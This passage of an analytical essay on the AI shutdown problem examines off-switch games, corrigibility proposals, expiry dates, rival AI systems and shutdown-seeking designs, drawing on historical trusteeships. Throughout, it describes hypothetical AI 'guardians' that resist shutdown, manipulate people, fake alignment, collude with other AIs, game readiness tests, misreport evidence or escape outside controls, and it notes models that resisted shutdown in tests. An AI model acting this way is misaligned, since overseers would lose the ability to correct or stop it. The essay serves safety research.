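*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists what such a system would have to do. It must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive the programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage, and it must preserve the programmers' control over any new systems it creates.

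Making an AI guardian step down is hard because a system that is off cannot pursue its goal, so almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid shutdown. Soares and colleagues considered a shutdown button and a reward for stopping when it is pressed. Suppose the system expects to score 10 by working normally. If the reward for stopping is 4, the system gains by keeping people away from the button. If the reward is 15, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by frightening them. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but it leaves the system with no reason to repair a broken button.

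*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports little progress since then in defining goals that are both useful and corrigible. Some recent models have resisted shutdown in tests, although they usually stopped resisting when given clearer instructions.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give an AI system a reason to keep its off switch working. Their system aims to give a person what she wants but is unsure what that is. It can carry out its plan without giving her a chance to stop it, propose the plan and wait for her decision, or switch itself off. If she always chooses what is best for her, the system never does worse by waiting, because she will approve a good plan and switch the system off to prevent a bad one.

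Real people make mistakes, and a simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose a good plan is worth +10 to the person and a bad one −20, and the system thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being good. Acting at once is then worth −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A judge who is right with probability *p* approves a good plan with probability *p* and a bad one with probability 1 − *p*, so deferring to her is worth:

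0.6 × 10 × *p* − 0.4 × 20 × (1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 8

This beats switching off only when *p* exceeds about 0.57. If the system is 95 per cent sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 10.5*p* − 1, so deferring is better only when *p* exceeds about 0.90.

| | 60% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acting at once | −2 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| Switching off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
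| Deferring to a perfect judge | 6 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Deferring to a judge who is right 80% of the time | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Accuracy the judge needs for deferring to be best | 57% | 90% | 98% |

A confident guardian therefore has little reason to defer to a weaker judge. If its confidence is justified, people do worse on average by keeping a veto. But suppose the guardian is 95 per cent sure of plans that are good only 60 per cent of the time. It will act anyway, and people will lose an average of 2 per plan. If it had deferred to the judge, who is right 80 per cent of the time, they would have gained an average of 3.2.

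Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that a self-driving car taking a toddler to school should not offer the child an off switch, but that an overconfident system will be difficult to correct. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers overconfidence a serious enough problem to defeat the purpose of the game. In Neth's example, an assistant that is 90 per cent sure its owner will like an expensive hotel does better by booking without asking once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2 per cent. The game was attractive because designers would not have to specify people's preferences correctly. But if the person's judgement is fallible, designers have to get the system's initial beliefs about those preferences right, which may be just as hard.

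Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks that arguments of this kind often exaggerate the difficulty because they overlook the information a request can give the system. Thorstad's dog would rather eat whatever it has found on a walk, but drops it when asked. An urgent request to shut down is likewise evidence that something is wrong.

The example partly supports this. If a judge who is right 95 per cent of the time rejects the plan, the system that was 95 per cent sure should become only 50 per cent sure. Acting is then worth −5, so it stops. But if the judge is right only 80 per cent of the time, the system remains 83 per cent sure and acting still looks worth about 4.8, so it goes ahead even after taking her rejection into account.

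Thorstad is mainly concerned with catastrophes, where a system should be more readily cautious. If the harm from a bad plan were 1,000 instead of 20, even the system that was 95 per cent sure would not act without approval. This is reassuring only if the system agrees with us about which outcomes are catastrophes. A guardian that believed it was governing well might not consider its own permanent rule a catastrophe.

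A guardian could also share people's aims completely and still have no reason to defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the person and the system different information. In one example, an assistant can see whether some code suits an old or a new operating system, but only the user knows which system she has. If the assistant always asks her before running the code, they gain 1 on average. They gain 1.75 if it asks only about new code, which could crash an old system, and runs old code without asking, since that does little harm on a new system.

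Garber and colleagues proved that a system that knows everything a person knows never needs to defer to her, even if she reasons perfectly. Giving her more information isn't a reliable fix, because in some cases the system's best policy is then to defer less. The proof covers a single decision, but a guardian that ran the hospitals, courts and tax offices might well know nearly everything its supervisors knew.

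### Values, uncertainty or outside constraint

Uncertainty thus gives a guardian the most reason to defer when people know something it does not, which becomes less likely as the gap in capability grows. Uncertainty may also fail to make a system defer if the system is uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, also found that programming errors in a system's model of what people value can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

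Another approach is to make accepting correction a value in itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a system five goals in strict order of priority: wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task as well as it can. No gain on the task can make up for a failure to wait, so the system would defer even to a judge who decided at random.

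Obeying a bad judge worsens results. If the system that was rightly 95 per cent sure obeyed the coin-tosser, its average result would fall from 8.5 to 4.25. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) found the same trade-off between obedience and results over many decisions. A robot that works out what a person wants can do better than one that follows every order, and the worse her judgement is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying. But if its model of her leaves out something she cares about, it obeys less than it should.

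People might reasonably let a capable guardian overrule them on most decisions. Whether it stays in power is different, because people who dismiss a good guardian can reappoint it, but those who keep a bad one may never get another chance to dismiss it. It therefore seems worth requiring the guardian to obey strictly on this one decision, even if people sometimes dismiss a good one.

Nayebi shows that a system can accept every correction and still do more harm than good if the people holding the off switch don't use it when they should. The guardian would also have to know whose orders count. South Africa argued for years that the UN had not inherited the League's authority over it. An AI guardian might face a genuine dispute of this kind between two governments, or between a company and its regulator. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions who should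 control an international off switch for AI and when they should use it.

Nobody has shown that training can reliably produce this priority in a very capable system. Nayebi's guarantees hold despite small errors in what the system learns, but not against every way an attacker might modify it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an unresolved disagreement about ordinary training. Paul Christiano argues that rewarding deference would make a system's deference increasingly stable, because a mostly corrigible system would help correct its remaining faults. Joe Carlsmith leaves open the possibility that training would produce systems that pretend to share their developers' goals to protect their own.

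People could also restrain a guardian from outside, for example by controlling its computers and electricity. Soares and colleagues warn against depending on this, since it means building a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". A guardian more capable than its designers might find a way out they had missed. Outside controls are still worth having in case the training fails, and they may be enough while the guardian is only slightly more capable than people. If it were far more capable, people would depend mainly on its willingness to step down, and they would need good evidence of that willingness before giving it power.

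### A fixed date, rising costs and refusal of recognition

Obedience was seldom the reason the historical guardians left. Other conditions helped bring about their departures, and people could try to build similar ones into an AI guardian's appointment.

Fixing an end date beforehand, as in Somaliland, would be the simplest method to copy. People could give the guardian legal powers and computer access that expire on that date unless renewed. They would not have to prove misconduct or win an argument about it, since the guardian would lose its position if they did nothing.

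An expiry date on a much more capable AI guardian's access is binding only if people still control that access or the guardian accepts the date. The guardian would also have years to persuade people to renew. It might do so honestly, by being useful, or dishonestly, by arranging for the date to fall during a crisis.

A guardian that did not care how long it governed would have less reason to do either. Thorstad discusses training systems to be neutral about how long they run, a method researchers have tested in simple coin-collecting games. The trained system prolongs the game about half the time, regardless of how many more coins a longer game would bring. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities to do good. The objection is weaker for a guardian, because people could extend its term if they wanted more of its help. But a system that prolongs half its games cannot be relied on to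 leave on time, so a neutral guardian would also need a rule against extending its own term.

Rising expense and casualties helped to push South Africa out, but this pressure would be harder to reproduce against an AI guardian, which has neither taxpayers nor soldiers' families to answer to. People could withhold the chips, electricity and maintenance it needs, but only while they still supplied them. Doing so would also hurt wards who relied on its services, and a capable guardian that expected such pressure could secure its own supplies in advance. Developers could instead give it a goal that penalizes ruling people against their wishes, but Soares and colleagues expect that a system with a motive to resist would look for actions that the definition of forbidden behavior does not cover.

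It may be easier to reduce what a guardian would lose by leaving, as the phosphate contract did for Australia in Nauru and the air bases did for Britain in Iraq. People could promise an AI guardian that its successor would continue the projects it cared about. For this to work, the guardian would have to believe the promise, and people would have to avoid promising it the powers they wanted back.

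Refusing recognition might work better against an AI guardian than it did against South Africa. South Africa had its own army and officials in the territory, whereas an AI guardian would at first have to act largely through people. After its term ended, banks could reject its payments, courts could disregard its orders, and soldiers could refuse to carry them out. They would only need to know that its term was over, not understand its reasoning, so this condition depends less on human intelligence than most of the others. Rost argues that using an override should never require more ability than people have, and refusing orders from a guardian whose term has ended comes close to meeting that standard.

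Refusal would protect people less as machines replaced those who could refuse. If a guardian operated the payment system and commanded armed drones directly, it would be little affected when bank clerks or soldiers stopped recognising its authority. It might also persuade many people that its term had not ended. To keep refusal effective, people would have to keep doing some essential jobs themselves, even when the guardian could do them better.

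### Other AI systems as the stronger party

In Syria and Lebanon, a British army stopped France from restoring its rule. Humans may have no force of their own that could stop a very capable AI guardian from holding on to power, but other AI systems might be as capable as the guardian. A rival system could detect the guardian's attempts to escape control and help people shut it down. The rival could also run essential services while people found a replacement, which would make dismissing the guardian much less frightening.

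These systems might side with the guardian instead. They could share its training and its faults, or have the same interest in weak human control. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a subtler reason for AI systems to help one another. Under some theories of rational choice, a system should treat its own decision as evidence of what similar systems will decide. If it helps them, it can expect them to help it, even if they have never exchanged messages or made an agreement. Conitzer's example concerns systems that want people to shut them down, but the same reasoning could apply to systems that want to stay in power.

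AI systems trained differently by different developers would be less likely to reason alike. People could also reward a rival system for exposing the guardian's misconduct, and stage offences by the guardian to test whether the rival exposed them. But a rival that recognised the test could pass it and still side with the guardian in a real crisis.

A loyal rival would create another difficulty, because a system strong enough to remove the guardian could itself be hard to remove. Syria and Lebanon had to ask for British troops to leave along with the French. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises a related worry, that a misaligned AI system might use an off switch to shut down other systems. It would be safer to let several rivals withhold what the guardian needs without giving any one of them the power to govern. At best, this would let people balance one capable system against another,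 and they would still need to ensure that the winner obeyed them.

### A guardian that wants to leave

Britain left Iraq willingly, and Conitzer considers how to make an AI system similarly willing to step down by giving it shutdown as its main goal. Its developers would put an off switch behind a fairly weak barrier and surround the whole setup with a much stronger one. A system too weak to reach the switch would do useful work as its second-best option. One that became dangerously capable would break through the weak barrier and turn itself off before it could break through the strong one.

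This is the only condition that might work better as the guardian became more capable, since greater ability would help it shut itself down. But the goal has to be exactly right. A system that could not reach its off switch might do something terrible to make people press it, and one that could shut itself down might first change the world so that nobody restarted it. Conitzer's informal proof that the design would work assumes that developers anticipate every dangerous ability, that each new system is only somewhat stronger than the one before, and that people stop building stronger systems once one has shut itself down. But people might prefer to restart that system behind a better barrier.

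The design suits a system under test better than a guardian already in office. If a guardian ran the food supply and then found a way to switch itself off, its wards might starve. Conitzer also worries about this kind of dependence. Belgium's hurried exit from the Congo showed the danger of a sudden departure. A guardian should therefore prioritize an orderly transfer of power over its own shutdown. That goal is much harder to specify, because somebody has to decide when the transfer is complete.

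### Who would certify that people were ready?

An AI guardian would probably have even more control over the evidence of its wards' readiness than Britain had in Iraq. It would hold most of the records and might also write the tests and explain the results. It could prolong its role by reporting real but minor failings and recommending a few more years, or end it early by overlooking serious ones, as Britain did.

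The guardian's help could also make people less ready to manage without it. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers who learned a new code library with AI assistance understood it less well and were worse at reading code and finding faults. Doctors or judges who relied on a guardian for twenty years might lose skills in a similar way. The guardian could then truthfully say that they needed it, even if it had never meant to make them dependent.

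Human supervisors might not correct this. Conitzer points out that shutdown by human decision works only if people can judge when it is necessary and then go through with it, and they may be tempted to keep the benefits instead. Officials who worked with the guardian might owe their positions to it, and voters might fear going back to worse hospitals. Supervisors can also underestimate wards even when they have nothing to gain, as the UN mission to Tanganyika did in 1954.

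Independent tests, like the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI research, would give people better evidence. Examiners could ask engineers to explain the power grid without help, then have them run part of it without the guardian for a month. If people fail these tests, they should get more training, but the guardian should still leave on the planned date. If each failure extended its term, the guardian would benefit from teaching them badly.

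An unchangeable date is also risky because people may be unready when it arrives, and some may be in danger, as the Assyrians were in Iraq. People could reduce this risk by taking back one service at a time, starting years before the date, and keeping the guardian available in case of disaster. Their elected institutions, not the guardian, would have to decide whether to call it back. A guardian that wanted to stay would have a reason to make these handovers fail, so people would need to run the services on equipment it could not reach.
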